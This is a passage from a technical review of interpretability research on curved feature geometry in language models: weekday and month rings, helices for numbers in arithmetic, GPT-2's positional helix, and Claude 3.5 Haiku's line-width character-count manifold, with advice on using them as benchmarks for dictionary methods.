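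They then used prompts that end just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation along the ring, halfway to the next day, changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far along the direction that separates early from late times, which lies outside the ring, changed the prediction by one to two hours. Llama thus represents the time of day, but not as a position between two weekdays.

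Sentences that are uncertain about the day don't fill the gaps between days on the ring either. Gupta and colleagues varied sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and read the activation at the full stop. If a sentence is evenly balanced between two days that are two apart, such as Monday and Wednesday, the point should be one day from each, whether the activation lies halfway along the ring or is an equal sum of the two directions. The measured points were only about 0.2 days from the nearer day. Sentences that named a definite day gave points at a similar distance, but the points for uncertain sentences were about a quarter closer to the centre of the ring. This fits a single day's feature that weakens as the text becomes less certain.

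The effect of moving activations gradually between days depends on the layer. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations from the average for one day to the average for the next, and the answer probabilities changed smoothly. Gupta and colleagues also found fairly smooth changes at layer 28 of 32, close to the output, but at layer 2 the probabilities changed little near each day and rapidly in between. They regard the early layer as more informative because the remaining layers still have to process the activation. Sensitivity to small changes was also lowest at the seven days, including at points further from the centre, which produces the spokes in the paper's title.

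This sensitivity pattern is weaker evidence than the tests with clock times. The seven day names are separate tokens, and their logits account for much of the pattern. When Gupta and colleagues removed all logits for weekday names, a smaller pattern with the same seven parts remained. They note that researchers don't fully understand why regions of low sensitivity arise, or whether these regions reliably mark where real activations lie.

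For weekdays in Llama, the evidence therefore favours seven separate states over an unbroken ring. It doesn't prove that each state is an independent feature, because a single two-dimensional feature with seven permitted values would leave the same gaps. Testing whether later layers use the angle or only detect each day would help distinguish the two. Months may behave differently, because the time of year varies continuously, many words are tied to parts of it, and in Mistral "winter" falls between two months. Repeating the experiments of Gupta and colleagues with dates and seasons would be a natural next step.

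### The calendar as a benchmark

The days of the week are a weak test of any method because there are only 360 ways to arrange seven points in a ring, ignoring starting point and direction. A method that orders the days at random has a 1 in 360 chance of producing the calendar order. Twelve months can be arranged in almost 20 million ways, so they are a better test of order. Experimenters who have to use days should repeat the test in several models.

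Charts can also fit so few points without capturing the ring. Any two points lie on a line, so four charts with one direction each can exactly reproduce the average activations for all seven days, even if one chart pairs Monday with Thursday. Individual activations are harder to fit this way because they vary around each average, but much of that variation is unrelated to the day of the week.

Gupta and colleagues measured how large this variation is in ordinary text. They collected 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in a weekday, and projected the last activation onto the plane of the ring. An activation was typically 0.65 times the ring's radius from the average for its day, while the averages for neighbouring days were 0.90 times the radius apart. The clusters overlapped so much that the gaps between them seemed filled.

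They then replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The typical distance fell to 0.23, and seven distinct clusters appeared. The preceding text mainly shifts the whole ring without turning it. A dictionary fitted to the raw activations could therefore place charts in the gaps for reasons unrelated to the days.

Engels and colleagues found the ring at many layers but not all of them, and the wording of the prompt can affect what an activation contains. In the arithmetic prompts that Gupta and colleagues tested, the seven day names account for 74 per cent of the probability of the next token, compared with 2 per cent in neutral sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train". Gupta and colleagues preferred the neutral sentences because a prompt that has a weekday as its answer may itself force the model into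 seven separate states.

A single ambiguous word can also cause problems. Karkada and colleagues left "May" out of one of their analyses of the months, presumably because the word is also a verb. They found that a language model's representations of the months became more circular from layer to layer if the prompt made clear that "May" was a month.

A usable reference has to specify the exact model, the layer, the token at which the activation was read, and every sentence template. For each day or month, it should give the full average activation, not only its position in a plot, along with the number of prompts and the spread around the average. It should also include the plane and the examples used to find it, which should be separate from those used for testing. Gupta and colleagues, for instance, fitted the plane to a third of their excerpts and analysed the rest. The reference should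 also record the directions outside the plane that distinguish the days or months, since the ring may be only the largest part of a curve that spans more dimensions.

The record should use the measured angle for each day. Seven equal steps of 51.4 degrees would introduce errors of several degrees, because the measured steps in Llama range from 44 to 60 degrees. For tests on ordinary text, the record should also include copies of each excerpt with the day replaced by each of the other six, so that a tester can remove the shift caused by the context.

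If the reference includes a smooth curve, it should mark which points somebody observed. Gupta and colleagues draw theirs through the seven averages with a cubic spline, a chain of smoothly joined polynomials. Let σ(u) be the point on this curve at position u, where u runs from 0 to 1 and day number d lies at d/7. To move an activation a from day s to position u, they use

a + σ(u) − c_s

where c_s is the average for day s. This preserves whatever the context has added to the activation. Between the seven averages, σ(u) depends on the choice of spline, so a dictionary that disagrees with the curve there has not made a demonstrable error.

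## Helices for numbers in arithmetic

A number has a last digit, which repeats every ten steps, and a size, which never repeats, so a ring alone cannot represent it. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that language models combine the two in a helix with several periods. They studied GPT-J 6B, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent right, respectively. The helix has a hundred points, compared with seven for weekdays and twelve for months, so it could be a much more demanding test, provided the proposed shape is correct.

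### Fitting the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark began with GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360 after the first layer. A Fourier transform of these activations had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The first principal component rose almost linearly from 0 to 99, but over the full range it jumped at 100, which suggests that GPT-J stores three-digit numbers differently. They therefore concentrated on numbers below 100. Their model of the activation for a number a is

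h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = (a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100))

with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each column of the matrix C is the direction in activation space that belongs to one entry of B(a). The Fourier transform suggested the first three periods. They added 100 because that wave was also strong and because people count in base ten, although they are cautious about such slow waves.

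The coordinates of 37, with those of 38 and 47 for comparison, are as follows.

| Component | 37 | 38 | 47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 37 | 38 | 47 |
| Period 2 | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Period 5 | (−0.81, 0.59) | (−0.81, −0.59) | (−0.81, 0.59) |
| Period 10 | (−0.31, −0.95) | (0.31, −0.95) | (−0.31, −0.95) |
| Period 100 | (−0.68, 0.73) | (−0.73, 0.68) | (−0.98, 0.19) |

The period-100 circle barely separates 37 from 38, but they are at opposite ends of the period-2 component. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* explains the need for several circles in the same way, with parity distinguishing 17 from 16 and 18. The three short periods don't separate 37 from 47. If every circle had radius 1, 37 would be 2.40 from 38 but only 0.62 from 47. In GPT-J, circles with longer periods tend to be larger, which weakens this effect, but the distances between numbers still have a clear period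 of ten. A chart centred on 37 may therefore include 27 and 47 before 36 and 38.

To find C, Kantamneni and Tegmark reduced the activations at each layer to 100 principal components, regressed these on B(a), and converted the result back to the full space. The directions they found were mostly perpendicular. The main exception was the sine of period 100, whose direction was similar to that of the linear component. These two entries of B(a) have a correlation of −0.78 over the numbers 0 to 99, so it is hard to divide the variation between them by regression. The division of the curve into a straight line and a slow circle therefore depends partly on the fit.

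### Patching the helix into a running model

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested whether the models use the helix with *activation patching*, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, given the prompts "37 + 25" and "52 + 25", they would run the model on the second prompt, replace the activation at 52 with the helix's point for 37, and measure how much the logit of 62, the answer to the first prompt, increased.

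They compared the helix with the full activation, the first nine principal components, the circles without the linear term, and a nine-term polynomial. The table gives the average increase in GPT-J at each method's best layer, over 100 prompt pairs.

| Task | Complete activation | Helix | Circles only | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
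| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix has 86 per cent of the effect of the full activation, compared with 74 per cent for the principal components. Dropping the linear term reduces the helix's effect only slightly. But the principal components do better than the helix on division, multiplication by 1.5 and the equation. GPT-J's activations must therefore contain something useful for these tasks that the helix leaves out, as Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge.

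Several controls support the result for addition. The helix still outperformed the principal components when it was fitted to 80 per cent of the numbers and patched in for the other 20 per cent. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no relevant effect. Removing the helix's directions from the activation did about as much damage as removing the whole activation.

They also tested continuity by fitting a helix with the single period 100 to all numbers that don't end in 3, then projecting 3, 13, 23 and so on into its space. These landed roughly where they belonged, with 93 between 89 and 95. Because the test points were again whole numbers, the experiment shows that the curve predicts the positions of missing numbers, but not that an activation halfway between 37 and 38 would represent 37.5 in the model. Gaps between known points also put the continuous weekday ring in doubt.

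A helix for a + b matched GPT-J's activations well at the equals sign, where the models produce the answer. At some layers it had more effect than 27 principal components. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models add by rotation, like the Clock in small networks, but they could not isolate the step that turns two helices into one. The fit at the equals sign was weaker in Llama, which they suspect uses additional methods.

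### Four claims about one shape

Kumar and colleagues re-examined the same three models, starting from the objection that researchers often infer too much from a successful *probe*, a simple model that reads a quantity from activations. They separate four claims: the activations contain the quantity, the activations form a particular shape, the shape represents that quantity and not a related one, and the model's output depends on the shape.

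They tested these claims for 108 quantities in addition and multiplication, such as the numbers themselves, their digits, carries and partial products. Each test covered one quantity in one model, task and layer, with one of three ways of preprocessing the activations, for a total of 4,860 combinations. They used only problems that the model had answered correctly, and read every activation at the final equals sign.

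The first stage averages the activations for each value of a quantity and looks for directions in which the averages differ. It keeps a direction only if the averages vary more along it than along almost all of its counterparts in 1,000 random reassignments of the values. Without preprocessing, 89 per cent of the combinations passed. This is weak evidence, because the quantities are arithmetically related. In 23 × 17, the units digit of the answer follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for that digit can succeed by reading the partial product. For most pairs of quantities, the directions overlapped more than expected by chance.

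The second stage compares candidate shapes within these directions. Here ω is 2π divided by a period T, and s is the value rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Shape | Coordinates | Combinations where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | s, s², s³ | 13 |
| Line | s | 0 |
| Circle | cos ωa, sin ωa | 4 |
| Open helix | cos ωa, sin ωa, s | 2 |
| Torus | cos ω₁a, sin ω₁a, cos ω₂a, sin ω₂a | 230 |
| Circle with a slight fixed drift in radius | three coordinates | 0 |
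| Ribbon | cos ωa, sin ωa, s, s·cos ωa, s·sin ωa | 1,208 |

A *ribbon* is a helix whose radius changes steadily with the value. The plain helix puts 7 and 97 at the same point on the period-10 circle, while a ribbon can put 97 further out.

Kumar and colleagues rank the shapes by *evidence*, the probability of the observed activations averaged over all the ways of placing the shape among them. Unneeded coordinates lower a shape's score because they spread its predictions too thinly. In all 338 comparisons that they call strongly supported, the best shape was a ribbon or a torus. To qualify, the best shape had to be far enough ahead of the runner-up, accurate enough on held-out data and stable enough under other settings.

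This result is limited evidence against the original helix, because the comparison did not include a helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The open helix it did include has only one period. The torus allows two, chosen from one detected period and its half, double and triple. If the detected period is 10, the choices are 5, 10, 20 and 30, which rules out 2 and 100. The ribbon's extra coordinates may therefore capture part of the circles that the other candidates lack. Kumar and colleagues say that their result refines the helix account and does not contradict it.

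Strong evidence for a ribbon also doesn't mean that its radius changes much, because the evidence adds up over every problem and every coordinate. A lead of 5 nats (a factor of about 150 in probability) is enough to separate two shapes. With 8,000 problems and nine coordinates, there are 72,000 measurements, so a very small improvement on each can produce that lead.

The third stage tests which quantity a shape belongs to. Kumar and colleagues listed related quantities in advance, removed their directions from the activations, and fitted the shapes again. They called the best shape *owned* if its advantage over the baseline grew, and *inherited* otherwise. Of the 1,330 shapes they could judge, 253 (19 per cent) were owned and 1,077 were inherited. None of the 217 shapes for the answer digits and carries were owned.

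These verdicts depend on the lists, which exist for only 46 of the 108 quantities. If a list omits a relevant quantity, a shape may wrongly count as owned. Removing the listed quantities' directions can also delete directions that belong to the quantity itself, which makes its shape look inherited. The helix has this second problem because the list for one of the numbers in a sum is its two digits. Suppose the activations form a perfect helix with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, and all numbers are equally common. Averaging over the numbers that share a tens digit cancels the three short periods and leaves the line and the period-100 circle. Averaging over those that share a units digit leaves the short periods and some of the line. Removing both digits' directions would then delete the entire helix, and the test would classify it as inherited.

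In the final stage, Kumar and colleagues replaced the activation within all of a probe's directions with its average, which reduced accuracy by 12.6 percentage points. Replacing it only within the directions that the shape occupies, of which there are at most five, reduced accuracy by 7.7 points, or 61 per cent as much. This share ranged from 32 per cent for addition in Llama to 70 per cent for addition in GPT-J. Owned shapes affected the output about as often as inherited ones (41 and 42 per cent of cases). The intervention shows that the directions matter, but it cannot show that the model uses the curve's shape, because it doesn't move an activation along the curve.

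Only 46 of the 1,330 combinations met the criteria for all four claims. Seventeen of them concern the numbers being added or multiplied, and none concerns the sum a + b, for which Kantamneni and Tegmark had proposed a helix at the same position. Kumar and colleagues regard 46 as a conservative count because each combination had to pass four thresholds. They did not test the token where each number appears, which is where Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix for a, so a dictionary fitted to number tokens needs its own version of this test.

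### A line, digits or a helix

In a simpler account, numbers lie on a straight line. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, read the values of numbers from activations with linear probes and changed the models' answers by adding vectors. Such a line exists, but it is too imprecise for exact addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to 50 principal components of GPT-J's number activations, with an R² of 0.997, and added numbers by adding their points on it. For sums below 100, this gave the right answer less than 20 per cent of the time, while GPT-J itself was right more than 80 per cent. A dictionary could therefore explain nearly all the variation in the numbers' size and still lose the information that distinguishes 37 from 38.

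Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, propose that language models represent each digit of a number on its own circle. They trained probes on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to map each digit to one of ten points around a circle. The probes got every digit right for 91 and 92 per cent of held-out numbers. Accuracy was below 20 per cent for most bases other than 10, and below 1 per cent when a single circle represented the whole number.

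Levy and Geva also moved an activation in Llama to the opposite side of one digit's circle. Doing this for the 7 in 375 should change the number to 325. The model's output changed exactly as intended in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, and was close in about half. An intervention based on a line succeeded in under 1 per cent of cases. The circles therefore have some effect on the output, but Levy and Geva think there may be other representations of the same number.

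For numbers below 100, digit circles are hard to tell apart from the helix. The circle for the units digit is the same as the period-10 circle. The circle for the tens digit resembles the period-100 circle, except that all the numbers in a decade, such as 30 to 39, share one point instead of spreading over 32 degrees. Replacing each point on the period-100 circle with the average for its decade loses only 3.2 per cent of the variance. Both accounts also fit the typical errors. GPT-J's wrong answers are exactly 10 too low in 46 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 28 per cent.

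Probe accuracy doesn't show that the digits form a circle. If the average activations for the ten digits are linearly independent, a linear map can place them around a circle in any order. Testing on held-out numbers doesn't rule this out, because their digits all occurred in training. A better control would repeat the fit with the digits in shuffled order around the circle. Levy and Geva do see circular patterns in principal components, which are computed without labels.

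The strengths of the waves provide another check. Any pattern over ten digits is a combination of waves with periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2. If the digits were ten equally distant states with no order, these waves would all have the same strength per dimension, and periods 10, 5 and 2 would still contain five-ninths of the variance. GPT-J's circles tend to grow with their period, which is therefore better evidence of a real order than the presence of the waves.

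### What the periodic features do

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reported periodic number features before the helix paper did. It found that low-frequency features, mainly in the feed-forward layers, approximate the size of the answer, while high-frequency features, mainly in the attention layers, determine remainders, such as whether the answer is even. According to *Close enough?* (2026), the evidence comes mainly from a fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, with extensions to GPT-J, Phi-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

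A peak in a Fourier transform is weaker evidence than it seems, though. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including older word embeddings, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same data and tested whether a linear classifier could read a number's remainder from its embedding. A transformer scored 85 for remainders modulo 10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored at chance, although its peak at period 10 was larger.

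Fu and colleagues prove that a peak is necessary but not sufficient for separating the remainders. The height of a peak depends on how far apart the average embeddings are for numbers ending in 0, 1, 2 and so on, but not on how widely the embeddings within each group are scattered. If that scatter is larger than the distance between the averages and lies in the same directions, the groups overlap. A tester should therefore check that the remainders are separable before using a network's periodic curve as a known answer. Large language models usually pass this check, since remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 could be read nearly perfectly from models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

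Nikankin and colleagues dispute that language models follow a general algorithm for arithmetic. As *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning as Use* (2026) summarises their work, models rely on a "bag of heuristics" spread over many neurons. This is compatible with the circles, because a neuron that responds to sums ending in 3, for example, can read them from a period-10 circle. But it undermines the inference that a model with a helix uses the Clock algorithm. *Rethinking Evaluation* also reports an experiment in which a model's activations came to represent remainders more clearly, but its accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits than those in its training data.

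*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence on how Llama 3.1 8B uses its number circles. The researchers gave the model questions such as "what month is six months after August?" as well as ordinary sums. For the August question, Llama computes 6 + 8 = 14 at layer 18, and later layers convert 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation into an ordinary addition prompt, Llama answered 14, or sometimes 114, in more than 60 per cent of cases, and never answered with a month. The ring of months for the answer appeared only at layers 22 to 25, after the addition, so Llama does not do this calculation by rotating points around the calendar ring.

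Feucht and colleagues found periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 in these activations. They isolated 28 neurons, grouped in clusters that each compute the sum for a different period. Directions they had fitted on ordinary sums also steered the answers about months, weekdays and hours. The researchers had to enlarge the circles tenfold to do this, and they suggest that the circles alone may not fully override the rest of the computation. Still, the directions worked on tasks they were not fitted on, which is strong evidence that Llama uses these periods.

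In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a different structure for longer numbers. They gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems that each add three ten-digit numbers, and examined the last layer's activations as the model wrote the fifth digit of the answer. The activations formed ten clusters, one for each output digit, and each cluster contained three strands, for an incoming carry of 0, 1 or 2. Activations with the same column sum form a path through several clusters, and their position along it varies smoothly with what Wen and colleagues call the carry potential. In 123 + 392 + 136, the columns to the right of the hundreds add up to 14 tens and 11 units, so the hundreds column has a carry potential of 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and receives a carry of 1.

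These paths came from UMAP, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions that can distort distances, although Wen and colleagues also report checks in the full space. Clusters by output digit are unsurprising in the last layer, where the model is about to choose that digit. The result is compatible with a helix at a two-digit number token, but it means that no single known curve describes how models represent numbers. *Close enough?* also cites work in which models add digit by digit, with separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when they read a three-digit number as one token.

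### Which parts of the helix to score

The helix is a fitted model of the activations, so a dictionary that differs from it may be more accurate. Suppose the radius of the period-10 circle doubles between 0 and 99, as it could on a ribbon. A perfect dictionary would then differ from the best constant-radius helix by about 4 per cent of the variance in that plane. This is about forty times the error of seven straight charts on an exact circle, so the helix's error would be larger than the differences between good dictionaries. Scoring against the helix would also favour any dictionary with the same error.

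The average activation for each number is a better reference than the helix because it doesn't depend on a formula. An experimenter can compute these hundred averages from half of the prompts and use the other half to estimate how reliable they are. The helix is then one possible description of the averages, alongside a ribbon with several periods and a description based on separate digits. If a dictionary predicts the averages better than the helix does, the experimenter should revise the helix rather than penalize the dictionary.

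Some properties of the helix are secure enough to score directly.

| Property | Strength of the evidence | Use in a score |
|---|---|---|
| Periods 2, 5 and 10 | Strong: spectra, readable remainders and interventions in several models | Require all three |
| Period 100 and the line | Good, but the fit cannot cleanly separate them | Score the two together |
| Periods 20 and 50 | From Llama at the answer position | Allow them, but do not require them at number tokens |
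| Order around the period-10 circle | Fairly good, if that wave is stronger than those with periods 10/3 and 2.5 | Score after checking the strengths |
| Order by size from 0 to 99 | Good for coarse order, poor for neighbouring numbers | Score between decades |
| Dimension of the span | Uncertain | Treat eight as a minimum |
| Constant radius, and points between whole numbers | Weak | Do not score |

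The plain helix spans eight dimensions at whole numbers. The six periods that Feucht and colleagues found would span eleven even without a linear term, too many for a rank-10 chart to contain. The principal components' advantage on three tasks also suggests that there are further dimensions. A score should therefore check whether a dictionary's directions include the planes of periods 5 and 10 and the direction for parity, without penalising the dictionary for returning additional directions.

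The curve that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted ends at 99, and GPT-J's jump at 100 gives no reason to expect it to continue smoothly. An atlas also should not join 99 to 0, because they lie at opposite ends of the helix's linear component, even though they are neighbours on every circle.

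## Curves for position in text

Researchers have to estimate the number helix from activations, but GPT-2's weights directly contain a longer curve, which encodes a token's position in the text. Attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different tokens, compares tokens in pairs and by itself gives little information about their order. GPT-2 therefore has a *position embedding*, a learned vector for each of the 1,024 positions a token can occupy. The model adds this vector to the token's own vector, and the sum is the activation that enters the first layer.

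### The helix in GPT-2's position table

The position vectors in GPT-2 small form a table with 1,024 rows of 768 numbers. In *GPT-2's positional embedding matrix is a helix* (2023), Adam Yedidia showed that training arranges these rows along a helix, in order of position. The helix lies in three dimensions that explain 90 per cent of the variance among the rows. An engineer designing the table by hand might instead use one of the 768 numbers to count positions, which would put all the rows on a straight line.

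The helix breaks down at both ends. Position 0 lies far from the others, so Yedidia leaves it out of his plots. GPT-2 users usually put a special token in this position, before the prompt. Position 1,023 is also an outlier, for reasons he doesn't know. The first hundred or so positions are more widely spaced than the rest and seem to use a partly different subspace. Without these positions, three dimensions explain substantially more of the variance.

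Yedidia compared nine versions of GPT-2, four from OpenAI and five from Stanford. He saw a clear helix in all of them except OpenAI's largest. The Stanford helices have more loops and are less regular than OpenAI's, and three dimensions explain less of their variance, so a tester has to specify which GPT-2 a reference curve comes from.

"Helix" here refers to the shape seen in these plots, not to a fitted formula. Gibson (2025) adds that the lengths of the position vectors vary only moderately after the first hundred tokens, which may help GPT-2 handle layer normalization, a step that rescales every activation to a standard size. Rescaling would erase most of the difference between positions on a straight line through the origin, whereas points on a winding curve would still differ in direction.

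### Position in later layers

The table gives the exact position vectors only where they enter the network. To follow position through later layers, Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the activation at place t in text c into four parts:

h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t)

Here μ is the average of all activations, pos(t) is the average at position t minus μ, and ctx(c) is the average over text c minus μ. The last term is the remainder. They used thousands of texts of 512 tokens and excluded the first token of each, which they regard as an artifact.

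In most layers of GPT-2, the vectors pos(t) form a smooth curve, often a spiral, but its number of dimensions depends on the counting method. On web text, counting the directions that stand out from noise gives 15 at layer 0 and between 9 and 14 in later layers. Song and Zhong also report the *stable rank*, which is the total squared size of the position vectors divided by their squared size along the largest direction. It is 2.05 at layer 0, so a single direction accounts for 49 per cent of the total. A few dimensions contain most of the curve, and about a dozen more contain small but detectable parts. A rank-10 chart could hold nearly all the variance, so the charts should again be limited to rank 1.

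Song and Zhong trace the low dimension to smoothness. They prove that if the similarity between two positions changes smoothly as either position changes, a few slow waves reproduce the whole table of similarities. With k waves, the error is at most

6D / (8k)^m

where D bounds the table's changes at the m-th order of smoothness. If m is 2, doubling the number of waves divides this bound by four.

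The smoothness comes from the training data. When Song and Zhong trained a small transformer on written addition problems, the similarities between its positions had visible jumps. The ten lowest frequencies explained about half of the pattern, compared with over 99 per cent in GPT-2. This network would be a useful control because it has ordered positions but no smooth curve for a dictionary to find.

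GPT-2 probably uses the curve to attend to nearby tokens. In more than 43 per cent of its attention heads, the position-dependent part of the score is highest for a token's own position at over 80 per cent of positions. Because the curve is smooth, neighbouring positions also score highly. This evidence comes from the weights, and Song and Zhong did not test what happens when an activation moves along the curve.

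### An exact answer at layer 0

The curve in a learned position table is much less uncertain than one measured from activations, because a tester can download the table and read off every point without choosing prompts, averaging activations or estimating noise. The row numbers also give the correct order of the points.

Layer 0 can also be used to test whether a dictionary can separate a sum into its parts, because each activation there is exactly one token vector plus one position vector, and both are known. This resembles the synthetic benchmarks, except that these vectors were learned in training. Yedidia reported in a comment on his post that the token vectors lie mostly outside the three dimensions of the helix, so a dictionary should be able to isolate the position curve.

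Position also has a large effect on GPT-2's activations. Song and Zhong divide the largest variation due to position in any direction by the largest variation of the activations as a whole. On web text the ratio is 1.00 at layer 0 and still 0.97 at layer 8. A dictionary that ignored position in GPT-2 would therefore miss the largest single component of the data, whereas the weekday ring is a minor component.

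A test at layer 1 or later should use that layer's averages pos(t) as the answer, rather than the table. When Song and Zhong ran GPT-2 on random tokens, the activations became about eleven times as long between layers 0 and 1 and turned almost perpendicular to their original directions.

### Counting the characters in a line

Some texts, such as old emails and source code, have lines of limited width. To predict where a line breaks, a model needs the number of characters since the last break, but its input is a list of tokens without their lengths. The model has to compute the count, so the resulting curve is not in any table.

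Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied this task in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones, using 28 widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku usually predicted the breaks correctly. In one example, the width is 50 characters and the current line, which ends with "also called", is 42 characters long. The word "tin" would fit, but "aluminum" followed by a full stop needs ten characters, including the space before it, so Haiku predicts a line break.

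A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, but as with the numbers in arithmetic, this doesn't mean the counts lie on a line. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions explain 95 per cent of the variance among the averages. The averages form a curve that looks like a helix in the first three dimensions and twists in a more complicated way in the other three.

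Ten features from a sparse dictionary with 10 million features cover this curve in overlapping stretches. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Two features are active for most counts, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. Together, the ten features reproduce the averages closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction. The stretches get longer as the count rises, so an atlas with equally long charts would not match this division of the curve.

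The averages hide some uncertainty in individual activations. Probes trained to predict the exact character count were typically off by five characters, so charts that span much less than five characters would mostly divide up noise.

The averages at the far end of the curve may partly reflect how close the line break is. A count of 148 can occur only in lines with a width of 150, always just before a break, whereas a count of 40 occurs in lines of many widths. Gurnee and colleagues found features that cover the same range of counts but respond differently to different line widths. A reference should therefore record the mix of widths behind each average.

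### Why the curve ripples

As the difference between two counts grows, the cosine between their average activations falls below zero and then rises above it again. Gurnee and colleagues call this *ringing* and attribute it to a shortage of dimensions.

Ideally, each count would resemble its close neighbours and be perpendicular to all other counts, but this would take far more than six dimensions. They work out the best compromise for points on a circle, where the similarity depends only on the angle Δ between two points. The best approximation keeps the strongest waves, for the same reason that months form a ring in word embeddings. With five dimensions and a very narrow range of similar neighbours, it is close to

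(1 + 2 cos Δ + 2 cos 2Δ) / 5

This is 1 at an angle of zero, 0 at 72 degrees, −0.25 at 108 degrees, 0 again at 144 degrees and 0.2 at 180 degrees. The rebound comes from leaving out the faster waves that would cancel it.

Gurnee and colleagues also found ripples in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. They note that GPT-2's position table was one of the first places where anyone observed ringing. The same trade-off could explain the helix that Yedidia found, although the simulation doesn't show how either model arrived at its curve.

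The ripples are mild enough that consecutive counts remain the most similar. A chart centred on 42 should therefore cover 40 and 44 before any distant count. This makes the count curve a simpler target than the number helix.

### Turning one curve against another

Haiku stores the line width on a second curve, at line-break tokens. To detect an approaching break, it has to compare the current count with this width. An attention head makes such comparisons by multiplying the current token's activation by one learned matrix and an earlier token's activation by another, then taking the inner product of the results. The larger the product, the more the head draws on the earlier token.

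A circle shows why curvature helps here. Suppose that counts and widths lie on the same circle, with 2 degrees per character, and that the matrices rotate the count forward by 10 degrees. For count i and width k, the inner product is

cos(2k − 2i − 10)

with the angle in degrees. It is largest when k exceeds i by 5, whatever the width of the line. If counts and widths lay on a straight line, the product would be a multiple of i times k. It would simply grow with both numbers and would not indicate when five characters remain.

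Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work much like this. Before one head's matrices act, the directions for a count and a width equal to it have a cosine of at most about 0.25. Afterward, the cosine is close to 1 for a count and a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

Haiku uses sets of about three heads with different offsets to track the number of characters remaining, because one head's output is nearly the same with 5 remaining as with 17. The heads' outputs add up to a third curve, which represents this number, and two dimensions contain 92 per cent of the curve's variance. Near the end of the network, the model represents this number and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

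These heads are evidence that Haiku uses the order of the counts along the curve. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a linear map can slide the count curve approximately along itself, which is impossible for most strongly curved lines. There is no comparable evidence for the weekday ring.

### Interventions on the count

Removing the count curve's directions from one early layer considerably increased Haiku's loss where the next token was a line break, but had little effect elsewhere. The comparison was removing the same number of random directions.

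In a second experiment, Gurnee and colleagues changed the count at the end of the "aluminum" prompt. They subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count c:

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

The researchers moved Haiku's activation to many known points along the curve at three neighbouring early layers, and adjusted the preceding token to match. Changing only the six dimensions containing the curve was enough to alter whether Haiku predicted a line break. The experiment used a single prompt, but moving the activation to many known points is more informative than deleting a subspace.

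They also used their account to predict an error. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@", which can mark the start of a section in files that list changes to code. Inserting these characters into the prompt, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. Test sentences for a count reference should therefore avoid code symbols.

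### The same count in open models

People outside Anthropic can't fit a dictionary to Haiku's activations, but they can download the models in which T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) reports similar curves. The paper's results are based on 1,000 web documents with lines of up to 150 characters.

| Model | Best layer | R² of linear probe | Variance in three dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
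| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.79 | 97.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.36 | 78.8% |

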